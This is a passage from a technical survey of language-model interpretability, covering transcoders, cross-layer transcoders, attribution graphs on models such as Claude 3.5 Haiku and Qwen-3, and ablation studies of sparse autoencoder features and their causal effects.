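The dot product is the same for every input, and only zᵢ varies. For example, let eⱼ = (0.5, 1, −3), and let two earlier features have the decoder directions (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The dot products are 2.5 and −2. On a text where the earlier features have the values 2 and 1.5, they contribute 5 and −3. With a constant of −0.5 and no other input, feature j has the value 1.5. On a text where the values are 0.4 and 1.5, the contributions are 1 and −3, and the ReLU sets feature j to zero. Most models normalize the residual stream before each layer, which multiplies all the contributions on a given input by a common factor.

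A connection that passes through an attention layer has one more factor that varies with the input, the attention weight. Each attention head, one of several parallel units in the layer, multiplies what it copies by this weight and by a fixed matrix.

The fixed part alone can suggest what a feature does. The dot products of a feature's encoder direction with the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary show which tokens directly activate it most. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames.

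Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether they could use such information to identify features without looking at any text that activated them. One feature in the ninth layer drew on earlier features for semicolons, opening parentheses, surnames and years. They guessed that it fired on semicolons between citations in parentheses. When they looked at the text, the examples that activated the feature most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

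In larger dictionaries, fixed connections are much harder to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined a feature that promotes the names of games in an 18-layer research model at Anthropic, and found that many of its largest fixed connections led to features with no clear relation to games. When millions of features share one residual stream, some directions overlap by accident, so two features that never fire on the same text can have a large dot product. Weighting each connection by how strongly the two features fire together moved related features to the top of the ranking. But it also ranked some near-zero connections highly, and it handles inhibition badly, because a feature that reliably switches another off will never fire alongside it. Researchers therefore need data from real text to tell which fixed connections matter in practice.

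### Comparisons with sparse autoencoders

A transcoder has a harder task than an SAE on the same output, because its input does not include the vector it must produce. Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether this made its features harder to interpret. They took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE trained on the same layer of Pythia-410M, shuffled them, and judged whether each had a recognizable meaning. They found 41 interpretable transcoder features and 38 interpretable SAE features, a difference that chance could easily produce. Of the interpretable features, 16 from the SAE but only 6 from the transcoder seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

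They also replaced an MLP layer's output with the dictionary's output and measured how much worse the model predicted text. On GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better with the same number of active features. However, the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same rate for SAEs, so the SAEs might have done better with a rate tuned for them.

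Dunefsky and colleagues' main case study was a task for which Hanna and colleagues had already analyzed GPT-2 small's neurons. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 37. Dunefsky and colleagues traced one prompt and found transcoder features in MLP layer 10 that received information about the starting year through a single attention head in layer 9. They then ran all 100 prompts of this form, with starting years from 1700 to 1799. The three features whose values varied most each responded to a range of years and raised the logits of the years after it.

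To compare features with neurons, they kept the k units in layer 10 that varied most across the prompts and set the rest to zero. Below 24 units, the transcoder features preserved more of the model's preference for later years than the neurons did. Adding the 24th feature made performance fall sharply because it raised the scores of all two-digit numbers about equally, and leaving it out removed the problem. The transcoder never quite matched the original layer, but a few of its features accounted for most of its performance. The 24th feature also shows a weakness of ranking units by variance, since a unit can vary a lot without helping. Ranking neurons by their effects might also have reduced the number of neurons needed, as it did in the later work on agreement circuits.

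Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a much larger difference in readability. They used TopK to fix the number of active features and added a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output:

f(x) = D TopK(Ex + a) + Sx + b

The matrix S can reproduce the linear part of the MLP layer, which leaves the features to explain the rest. This design is called a skip transcoder. In the detection test, a language model reads a written explanation of a feature and judges which of 100 text samples activate it. Half do, so guessing scores 50%. The table gives detection scores and the increase in the model's prediction loss when the dictionary replaces the layer, all in percent.

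| Model | Active features | Detection: SAE | Detection: transcoder | Detection: skip | Loss increase: SAE | Loss increase: transcoder | Loss increase: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 70.2 | 78.7 | 80.9 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 67.2 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 72.7 | – | 83.8 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 71.7 | – | 79.4 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
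| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 75.8 | – | 79.6 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

Skip transcoders beat SAEs on both measures in every row. Plain transcoders were more readable than SAEs but did more damage to the model's predictions, contrary to what Dunefsky and colleagues had found. The damage also grew when the transcoder could use 64 features instead of 32. This is odd and suggests a problem in training.

Skip transcoders have low loss, but some of what they reproduce has no readable explanation, which the table doesn't show. S is a dense matrix, and Paulo and colleagues left its interpretation to future work. Some of the readability gain may also come from reading the layer's input rather than from predicting its output. The SAEs that Paulo and colleagues tested read the output, while those in the blind comparison by Dunefsky and colleagues read the input, as transcoders do, and were almost as readable as transcoders.

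On other tests, Paulo and colleagues found little difference between the two kinds of dictionary. Classifiers built on a few features did about equally well with either. Both showed feature absorption, in which a general feature, such as "starts with L", fails to fire on a token like "lion" because a more specific feature fires instead.

The most closely matched comparison comes from image generation. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders and SAEs on FLUX.1, a model that turns noise into a picture over several steps and processes text and image in separate streams. They compared the two methods at three depths in each stream, changing only the training objective. Transcoders reached an equal or modestly better balance of sparsity and accuracy.

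Mazur and colleagues also tested whether the connections between features helped to control the model. They tried to overcome its tendency to give certain objects their usual color, and people who didn't know which intervention had produced each image labeled the results. Changing features picked from the transcoder's graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen only because they fired together with the target, which an SAE could also identify.

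### Cross-layer transcoders and the replacement model

With a separate transcoder at each layer, a trace can become very long. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Models often keep strengthening information in this way as the residual stream grows from layer to layer.

A cross-layer transcoder can represent the whole chain with features in the first layer. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If z_k holds the feature values at layer k, the predicted output of MLP layer l is

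ŷ_l = Σ_{k≤l} D_{k→l} z_k

where D_{k→l} holds the decoder directions from layer k to layer l. Training minimizes the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty on each feature of

λ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖zᵢ)

where dᵢ now joins all the decoder directions of feature i into one long vector. The tanh function levels off, so beyond a certain point a higher feature value costs almost nothing more, and the penalty comes close to counting the active features.

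Replacing all the MLP layers with these features, while keeping the attention layers, produces what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. With it, the replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Separate transcoders at each layer matched the original less often.

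For this reason, researchers study a local version of the replacement model, built for a single prompt, rather than the free-running one. They run the original model on the prompt and record the feature values, add each layer's reconstruction error back as a constant, and freeze the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values on that prompt. The local model's output then matches the original's exactly. This match is no evidence that the features are right, because the constants would make up for an error of any size.

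An attribution graph describes the local model. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the errors and the most likely output tokens. The weight of an edge between two features is the first feature's value times the strength of the connection between them, including paths through the frozen attention layers. The weights of the edges into a feature therefore add up to its value before the threshold. Error nodes have only outgoing edges. A short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning usually cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the explained behavior, and researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

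### The graph for Dallas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to the commercial Anthropic model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a version of the question that Arora and colleagues later traced through neurons. The model might answer "Austin" from a memorized association or by first identifying the state as Texas.

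The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals in general. Together, the Texas and "say a capital" features activate "say Austin" features. Another path leads from the Dallas features to Austin without going through the Texas features.

Invented numbers show how to read such a graph. Let each group be a single feature with a threshold of 1, and let the "say Austin" feature have these incoming edges:

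| Source | Value | Connection | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Say a capital | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Dallas | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Error | – | – | −0.2 |

The edges add up to 3.5, which is above the threshold, so the feature has the value 3.5. Suppose also that the edge from Dallas to Texas is 3. If a researcher sets the Dallas feature to zero, its direct edge of 0.5 disappears. The Texas feature also falls from 4 to 1, which reduces its edge to "say Austin" to 0.5. The graph predicts that "say Austin" will fall to 0.5 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.5, while "say a capital" stays at 3.

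Lindsey and colleagues tested predictions of this kind in the original model after fixing the groups and their labels. They suppressed each group by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value. Suppressing Dallas weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital. They then took the California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed Texas and activated the California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the middle step, because a memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not lead us to expect Sacramento.

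### How far the interventions confirm the graphs

Not every successful intervention is independent evidence for the graph. Researchers apply a change over a range of layers and hold the MLP outputs in that range at values computed in advance. Within the range, the direct effect of one feature on another has to match the graph, because both come from the same dot products. Only the predictions about features further downstream and about the output can fail. Researchers also have some freedom in the case studies. They usually pick the range of layers with the largest effect, and they often have to push features well below zero to change the answer.

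In broader tests on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph in turn and compared the graph's estimate of its influence on each later feature with the actual change. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The disagreement grew over further layers, and was much larger for the sizes of the changes than for their directions. The graphs are thus fairly reliable over short distances and for identifying which features matter, but poor at predicting how much a distant feature will change.

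Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One reason the graphs often fail is that they treat attention patterns as frozen. For example, when asked which year World War II ended and given three lettered options, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" for 1945. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't explain why the model attended to that option rather than the others. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later described a way to explain attention patterns by interactions between features and to add these interactions to the graphs.

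In other cases the dictionary itself fails. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the model's refusal to its source. Features can also be too narrow. The researchers collected twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The "say a capital" group in a published graph may likewise be several narrower features that a person judged to belong together.

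### Planning a word ahead in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used transcoders at each layer of five open Qwen-3 models from Alibaba, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to test whether the models plan. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", because the word to come is "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen count this as planning only if an internal representation of "accountant" causes the model both to write that word later and to choose a preceding word that fits it. Reading the future word from the activations isn't enough, since the model may not use that information.

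All the models nearly always wrote "a" where it was correct. Only the 14-billion-parameter model was also reliable on "an", and the two smallest never wrote "an". The graphs for the largest model contained features for "accountant" that activated "say an" features. To test many examples, the researchers selected only features that were active on the last token and either promoted the planned word or responded to it in at least five of their ten strongest text examples.

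Setting these features to zero made the correct article less likely on "an" examples, and multiplying their values by five made it much more likely where the model had failed. Neither change had much effect on "a" examples, where the model's default is right. Removing random features sometimes hurt as well, but boosting them didn't help.

The direction for "accountant" might happen to overlap with the output direction for "an", which would explain the effect without any planning. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features again while holding all the other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, and boosting now hurt about as often as it helped, so most of the original effect must have passed through other features. They didn't compare transcoders with SAEs or neurons, so the study can't show that transcoders were necessary. But the result depends on connections between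 features, which an SAE on the MLP outputs wouldn't have provided.

Planning over a longer distance was rare. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, after a line ending in "grab it", activates features for "rabbit" before starting the next line, and that changing these features changes the line. They found such features in about half the poems they examined. The larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they seldom shaped the line to lead up to it.

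### The same output by a different computation

A transcoder can be wrong about a layer in a way that an SAE can't. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that SAE features only describe what an activation contains, whereas a transcoder also implies how the layer produced it. Two different procedures can give the same outputs on all the training data, so a transcoder can match the layer's outputs but compute them differently. Olah's note, which he presents as preliminary, constructs such a case.

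The layer to be explained takes the absolute value of every number in its input, using two neurons for each:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs finds these neurons. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly, for example 5% of the time. The transcoder now learned a feature that recognizes p as a whole and outputs p, although the original layer has no such feature. The sparsity penalty favors the extra feature because it explains p with one active feature instead of three.

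In a simplified version, the extra feature equals ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and is added to each of the first three outputs. On p, the feature equals 1 and the output is correct. If x₂ falls to 0.5, the layer returns (1, 0.5, 1) in these positions, but the feature alone returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A graph built on this feature would wrongly show that the first output depends on the second input. Real training data also contains repeated text. Since language models memorize some text, a feature for a repeated passage might accurately describe the layer or might exist only in the transcoder, and we can't tell which from the reconstruction error.

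One reply is that a transcoder has little room to go wrong, because it must match the original after every layer, with only one nonlinear step at a time. Olah compares this to two sorting programs, which may work differently but are probably the same program if their memory has to agree after every step. The toy model shows that this constraint reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Another reply is to train the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of gradients that records how much each output would change with each input. In the example, the extra feature gives the first output a gradient of 1 with respect to the second input, where the true value is 0. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, estimated with random vectors to save compute. The memorized feature disappeared, although some other features remained slightly distorted. He doubts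 that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model. If superposition spreads a feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian will contain small terms from those other features, which a good explanation should leave out.

The argument from matching every layer is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because their features can write directly to much later layers. Suppose a model computes B from A in one layer and C from B in the next. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features for A can write both B and C, which leaves the graph with no step from B to C. This shortcut has a smaller sparsity penalty. If a feature has one decoder direction of length 1, adding another of length 1 for a later layer raises ‖dᵢ‖ from 1 to √2, or about 1.41, whereas a separate feature for the later step would bring the total length to 2. The tanh in the penalty increases the shortcut's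 advantage. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows this happening in a small Boolean model whose true circuit was known. Ameisen and colleagues had warned of the same risk in the Copenhagen example, where the single early feature hides an exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthen each other.

It isn't clear how much this matters in large language models. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the 18-layer model and its replacements, cross-layer transcoders predicted the direction of the changes about as well as separate transcoders did, and their errors built up slightly more slowly over many layers. But the largest dictionaries, which reconstructed the model's activations best, were slightly worse than smaller ones at predicting the effects of disturbances.

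## Ablating single features: activity compared with causal effect

A feature that fires whenever a concept is present may still have no effect on the output. Ablation tests this by removing the feature on text where it is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest positive result so far. Removing nine SAE features from Gemma 2 2B cut its accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features that were active about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Other studies have found features that follow a concept closely but have little or no effect on the output, or have an effect their labels don't describe.

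### What the ablation removes and what it keeps

Hoang and colleagues set the chosen features to zero and left the SAE's reconstruction error in the activation. If they had also removed the error, the resulting damage would have looked like an effect of the features. Suppose the reconstruction alone lowers accuracy from 100% to 90%, and the reconstruction without a certain feature lowers it to 88%. Removing the feature lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points, but comparing 88% with 100% would make the effect look like 12.

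The choice of control matters just as much, because most features in a large dictionary are inactive on any given token. Removing nine at random would usually change nothing, so almost any active feature would look important by comparison. Ablating a control that fires as often and as strongly as the tested feature changes the activation on as many prompts and by about as much. Any remaining difference in effect should then come mainly from the directions removed.

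### Features shared by in-context tasks

Hoang and colleagues used four tasks in which the prompt supplies the pattern to follow. In sequence copying, a string of random words appears twice, and the model must repeat the word that followed it the first time. In the word content task, the prompt assigns a label to each set of trigger words, and the model must find the triggers among distractors and give their label. The rule task uses rules about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin". In the translation task, the prompt gives a few translated words, and the model must translate another.

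They kept features that were active at the last token on at least 90% of all examples for a task, and on at least 90% of the examples within at least 90% of the task's 1,000 prompt families. This favors features tied to the task over features tied to particular words. They then removed all the selected features together at that token, using only examples that the unmodified model had answered correctly. They did this for three SAEs on the same layer, each with about 65,000 features. Matryoshka BatchTopK is a version of BatchTopK that trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. The controls are averages over 20 matched sets.

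| SAE | Task | Features removed | Accuracy (%) | Matched controls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Copying | 5 | 95.7 | 98.3 |
| ReLU | Word content | 25 | 76.5 | 93.4 |
| ReLU | Rules | 78 | 71.3 | 94.4 |
| ReLU | Translation | 27 | 89.9 | 98.7 |
| TopK | Copying | 5 | 65.1 | 95.7 |
| TopK | Word content | 9 | 18.4 | 93.6 |
| TopK | Rules | 22 | 47.1 | 95.7 |
| TopK | Translation | 14 | 72.9 | 98.2 |
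| Matryoshka | Copying | 4 | 64.3 | 95.8 |
| Matryoshka | Word content | 14 | 19.9 | 94.7 |
| Matryoshka | Rules | 20 | 17.9 | 92.1 |
| Matryoshka | Translation | 16 | 66.0 | 97.5 |

In all 12 combinations, removing the selected features did more damage than removing the controls. Hoang and colleagues selected features by their activity without looking at their effects, so this result was not guaranteed. The size of the drop varied widely. The ReLU SAE gave the smallest drop on every task, although it had the most selected features on three of the four. Since the model and layer were the same, the difference must come from how the dictionaries divide the activation. The ReLU dictionary may spread the same information over more features, including some that missed the 90% cutoff.

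These results are for whole sets of features, and Hoang and colleagues say the results don't show that every feature in a set is necessary. Setting a feature to zero also removes activation that is almost always present on these prompts. If that activation hardly varies, replacing it with its average would have almost no effect. The experiment therefore shows that the model depends on these features being active, but not that it uses changes in their values to choose an answer.

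### A counter and an adjective feature without visible effects

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, found SAE features that seemed to have no effect. They trained two-block transformers on artificial languages whose generating rules are known, and trained SAEs on the first block's output. One language consisted of arithmetic expressions with the operator first, so an operator that takes two arguments needed two expressions after it. An SAE for this model had a feature that fired when exactly one more expression was needed.

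If the model used this feature to decide when to stop, forcing it on should have made the model finish early. Menon and colleagues fixed it at its largest absolute value, at zero, and at the negative of its largest value. In the four examples they report, which needed between one and eight more expressions, the model always wrote the correct number. Similarly, in a model trained on a simple fragment of English, fixing a feature for adjectives at various values barely changed the mix of parts of speech or the share of grammatical sentences.

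The counter feature accurately tracked how much of the expression remained, but changing it didn't change when the model stopped. Each test changed only one feature, so the second block may have obtained the same information elsewhere. The experiment shows that a strong correlation isn't enough to establish a causal effect, but because the models were very small, it doesn't show how often such features occur in a large model.

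### Single-token features across layers and SAEs

Features that respond to one word are easy to check, because the label predicts which output token should change. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested them at 208 layers, counting each pairing of a model and an SAE family separately. They chose features whose decoder direction was unusually close to one token's embedding, removed each one wherever it was active, and averaged the change in that token's logit over those positions. The controls were random features of similar strength from the same SAE. Because the average covers only positions where the feature was active, matching the controls on frequency matters less here.

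In 178 of the 208 layers, the token's logit fell significantly more than it did for the controls. "Recovery" in the table is the share of features whose token's rank after the ablation was no worse than about twice its previous rank. Cho and colleagues found this rank with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to the activation at the same layer.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Recovery (%) |
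|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 70.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 90.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 97.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 95.5 |

Many of these effects are real but tiny. Features for ordinary nouns made up about half of those tested, and removing one lowered its token's logit by 0.063 on average, which reduces the odds of that token by about 6%. The average was 0.522 for numbers and digits. The effect also grew with depth, from 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.262 in the last for the Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. But removing early features caused 4 to 16 times as much disruption in the layers that followed as removing late ones.

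Some of the late effect follows almost directly from Gemma 2's use of the same vectors to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. Removing a direction close to the embedding of "dog" just before the output will therefore tend to lower the logit of "dog". Cho and colleagues checked for this by comparing the features with others equally close to a token embedding, and the difference remained significant in eight of the nine cases they tested.

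They interpret the high recovery with Llama Scope as redundancy, with other features compensating for the missing one. But ablating a feature that contributed very little would also leave the rank almost unchanged. The Llama Scope SAEs in the table are also for different models than the other SAEs, so it is hard to separate the SAE's influence from the model's. The comparison is cleaner in Gemma 3 1B, where changing only the SAE family raised the number of significant layers from 9 to 18.

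Choosing features by what their weights predict gives larger effects. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiplied each decoder direction by the model's output matrix to see which tokens it would promote, and looked for features whose top tokens were variants of one word. About a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 met this criterion. Zeroing one of these features, on the text where it was most active, changed its top token's logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. Zeroing a different feature of matched size at the same position changed that same logit by only 0.02 to 0.13. Because the logit was always for the first feature's top token, the comparison confirms that the weights predict which token a feature affects, but it doesn't show that these features matter more to the output as a whole.

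### When the label doesn't describe the effect

Broader labels usually describe the text that activates a feature, not its effects. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in the chat model Qwen3-1.7B that fired on phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", and labeled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" while steering it with this feature at various strengths (negative strengths suppress the feature).

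Without steering, 87.5% of the answers contained a disclaimer. Suppressing the feature at −1,000 reduced this share to 3.1%, as expected from its label. But strengthening it at +500 also reduced the share, to 34.4%, and the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher. Most of these answers were repetitive, and only 12 of 96 passed a check for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary.

The clearer case came from Gemma 2 2B. Suppressing a similar feature reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised answers in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. Of the texts, 88.9% passed the same check. This voice would not be expected from the feature's original label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found no other coherent change of this kind among the 50 Qwen features they screened, so the two examples don't show that it is common. Steering this strong may also push a feature well outside the range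 where its label was meant to apply.

Hoang and colleagues found a similar problem without such large interventions. They removed one feature at a time on many prompts and recorded how all the logits changed. If a feature always promotes the same words, these changes should point in the same direction. They selected 239 features across the four in-context tasks and three SAEs, counting a feature once for each task where it appeared. Only three had effects in a consistent direction, and another three had effects confined to a few directions. The effects of 74 were too diffuse for a simple description, and the remaining 159 fit none of the patterns in the analysis.

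This makes sense for a feature that helps the model copy, since it has to help raise the logit of "apple" on one prompt and of "car" on another. Such a feature could have one function without promoting a fixed set of words. But the same analysis also found few consistent directions among features that Hoang and colleagues selected for their role in recalling a city's country, only 25 among the 10,632 features with enough data.

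### Causal dimensionality and dictionary size

Larger dictionaries contain more features that fire, but the number with a noticeable effect may grow more slowly. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, propose a measure of how many directions in a layer affect the output. Let J(x) be the matrix of gradients of all the logits with respect to the activation h on input x. They average JᵀJ over many inputs, giving a matrix Σ whose eigenvalues measure how strongly small changes along its eigenvectors affect the logits. If pᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue's share of the total, the causal dimensionality is

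κ = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

With four equal eigenvalues, κ is 4. If one eigenvalue has 97% of the total and the other three have 1% each, κ is about 1.2, because nearly all the influence lies along one direction. κ can't exceed the number of dimensions in the activation, which is 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B.

Calculating κ exactly would take about 2,300 backward passes for each input, so Sarkar and Deka estimated it from SAEs. They gave each feature an attribution score, the average size of its value times its gradient, and counted the features above a threshold. They set the threshold so that 328 of the 16,384 features in the smallest dictionary (2%) passed, and used the same threshold for larger dictionaries.

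As the dictionary grew 64-fold, to about a million features, the number of features that fired grew 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566. The number whose estimated effect was above the threshold grew only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427, so most of the additional active features had little estimated effect. Sarkar and Deka fitted a curve to these counts and estimate κ at about 1,990.

The estimate of κ is much weaker than the comparison of growth rates. Its confidence interval runs from 545 to 5,130, well above the maximum possible value. The counts for the seven dictionary sizes were 328, 240, 171, 532, 488, 763 and 1,427. The last doubling in size nearly doubled the count, which is hard to reconcile with a curve leveling off. SAE features also needn't match directions of influence one-to-one, since several features can share a direction.

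Even the slower growth depends on choices in the measurement. With two looser thresholds, the count grew 12-fold and 21-fold, so the result failed the robustness test that Sarkar and Deka had specified in advance. They also had to choose SAEs with similar numbers of active features per token. In another series of SAEs, where this number varied, the count rose from 328 to 28,801. The scores are also only estimates of effect. Their rank correlation was 0.84 with the effects of patching, but 0.36 with the effects of setting features to zero. The scores are therefore poor evidence that a wider dictionary contains proportionally fewer features that matter under ablation, although this may well be true.

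### Why activity is a poor guide to effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why common ways of choosing features can miss those that matter under ablation. Let z be a feature's value, with a decoder direction of length 1, and let g be the gradient of the output along that direction. Ablation changes the feature's value by −z, so its average effect is approximately

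−E[zg] = −E[z]E[g] − cov(z, g)

where E is the average over prompts. If the feature fires at several positions, their contributions add up. The first term uses only averages. The covariance term is large when the feature tends to be active on the same prompts where the output is sensitive to it.

For example, suppose feature A has the value 2 and a gradient of 0.1 on all of ten prompts. The predicted effect of removing it is −0.2. Feature B has the value 5 and a gradient of 1 on one prompt, and both are zero on the other nine. Its average value is 0.5 and its average gradient is 0.1, so the first term is −0.05. The covariance is 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, which brings the total predicted effect to −0.5. Ranking by average activation puts A ahead of B, but the predicted effect of removing B is two and a half times as large. The covariance can also have the opposite sign and cancel the first term.

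A linear probe, which predicts the output from a feature's value, can fail for another reason. Suppose two coordinates of an activation are equal on all ordinary prompts, and the model's output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but changing that coordinate alone has no effect. A model that used only the first coordinate would give the same outputs on those prompts, so no statistic based on the activations and outputs could distinguish the two models. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Distinguishing the models requires an intervention or their gradients.

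A probe can also be applied at the wrong token position. Guo and colleagues' probe read only the final position, while many features fired earlier in the prompt. On GPT-2 and two Gemma 2 models, for about a third of the features they selected, the probe predicted almost no effect from ablation, although the gradient predicted a noticeable one.

Guo and colleagues tested these predictions on four models, using tasks such as recalling capitals, arithmetic and few-shot patterns. When removing a single feature had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe scored below chance partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the feature ranked first by FDFI, a feature-importance method, hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the 23rd-ranked feature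 raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example after the main analysis.

They then used each method to choose up to ten features per task and removed them together on new prompts. On every task and model, the sets chosen by gradient had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probes. Compared with FDFI, which accounts for dependence between features, the gradient did better on three models but worse on Gemma 2 2B. A larger effect doesn't mean that a feature is easier to explain or more specific to the task.

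Activity is still useful for finding candidates, as the in-context experiments show. Hoang and colleagues chose features that were active on nearly every prompt. If such a feature's value is almost constant, the covariance is close to zero, so this source of error largely disappears. But the average gradient still can't be inferred from the feature's activity, and only the ablation could show that the features mattered.

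### Used features that an ablation can miss

Ablating a feature can change nothing because another feature has the same effect, and attribution scores can miss such features too. Suppose the output is the smaller of 1 and h₁ + h₂, and both features equal 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, and both gradients are zero.

Turning a feature on where it is normally absent can reveal this kind of redundancy. If both features start at 0, raising h₁ to 1 raises the output to 1. Menon and colleagues forced their features to high values as well as to zero, so their null result is more informative than one from ablation alone. Redundancy could still explain it, because if a model follows the majority of three copies of a signal and all three agree, turning any one copy on or off has no effect.

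Removing features in groups is a better test, but a dictionary of 65,536 features has over two billion pairs, so a researcher needs a reason to choose a particular group. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen grouped three Qwen features related to philosophy, self-disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them at −500 left the control tasks, such as writing a recipe, intact. Suppressing all three at that strength sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe but with meaningless codes in place of its content. A strict test for such codes flagged 7 of 72 outputs. It flagged none of the 360 outputs from five other groups of three features, which were matched to the first group by the size of the change they caused.

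This suggests that the three features can partly substitute for one another. However, suppressing three features also changes the activation more than suppressing one. When the researchers doubled the suppression strength on the philosophy feature to make up for this, the test flagged only 1 of 90 outputs, but with so few cases the difference is uncertain. The other groups also damaged the text, often making it more repetitive than the original group did. The result therefore concerns one unusual kind of damage, and it comes from subtracting fixed amounts at every token rather than removing however much of each feature was present.

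A direction can also affect the output when its SAE feature never fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) demonstrates this in a toy model that stores 22 concepts in eight dimensions. Some pairs of concepts point in opposite directions, d and −d. A feature along d matches both perfectly if the comparison ignores sign, but it fires only for the first. Removing the feature when the second concept is present does nothing, because its value is already zero, while subtracting d still steers the model toward that concept. Of the 22 features that matched a concept's direction, 2 never fired for that concept in a well-trained SAE and 17 never did in a poor one. In a small check on GPT-2, the same was true of one match out of seven. The toy model shows how this mismatch can arise, but its counts don't show how common it is in language models.

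## Principal components and sparse features: reconstruction, random controls and the days of the week

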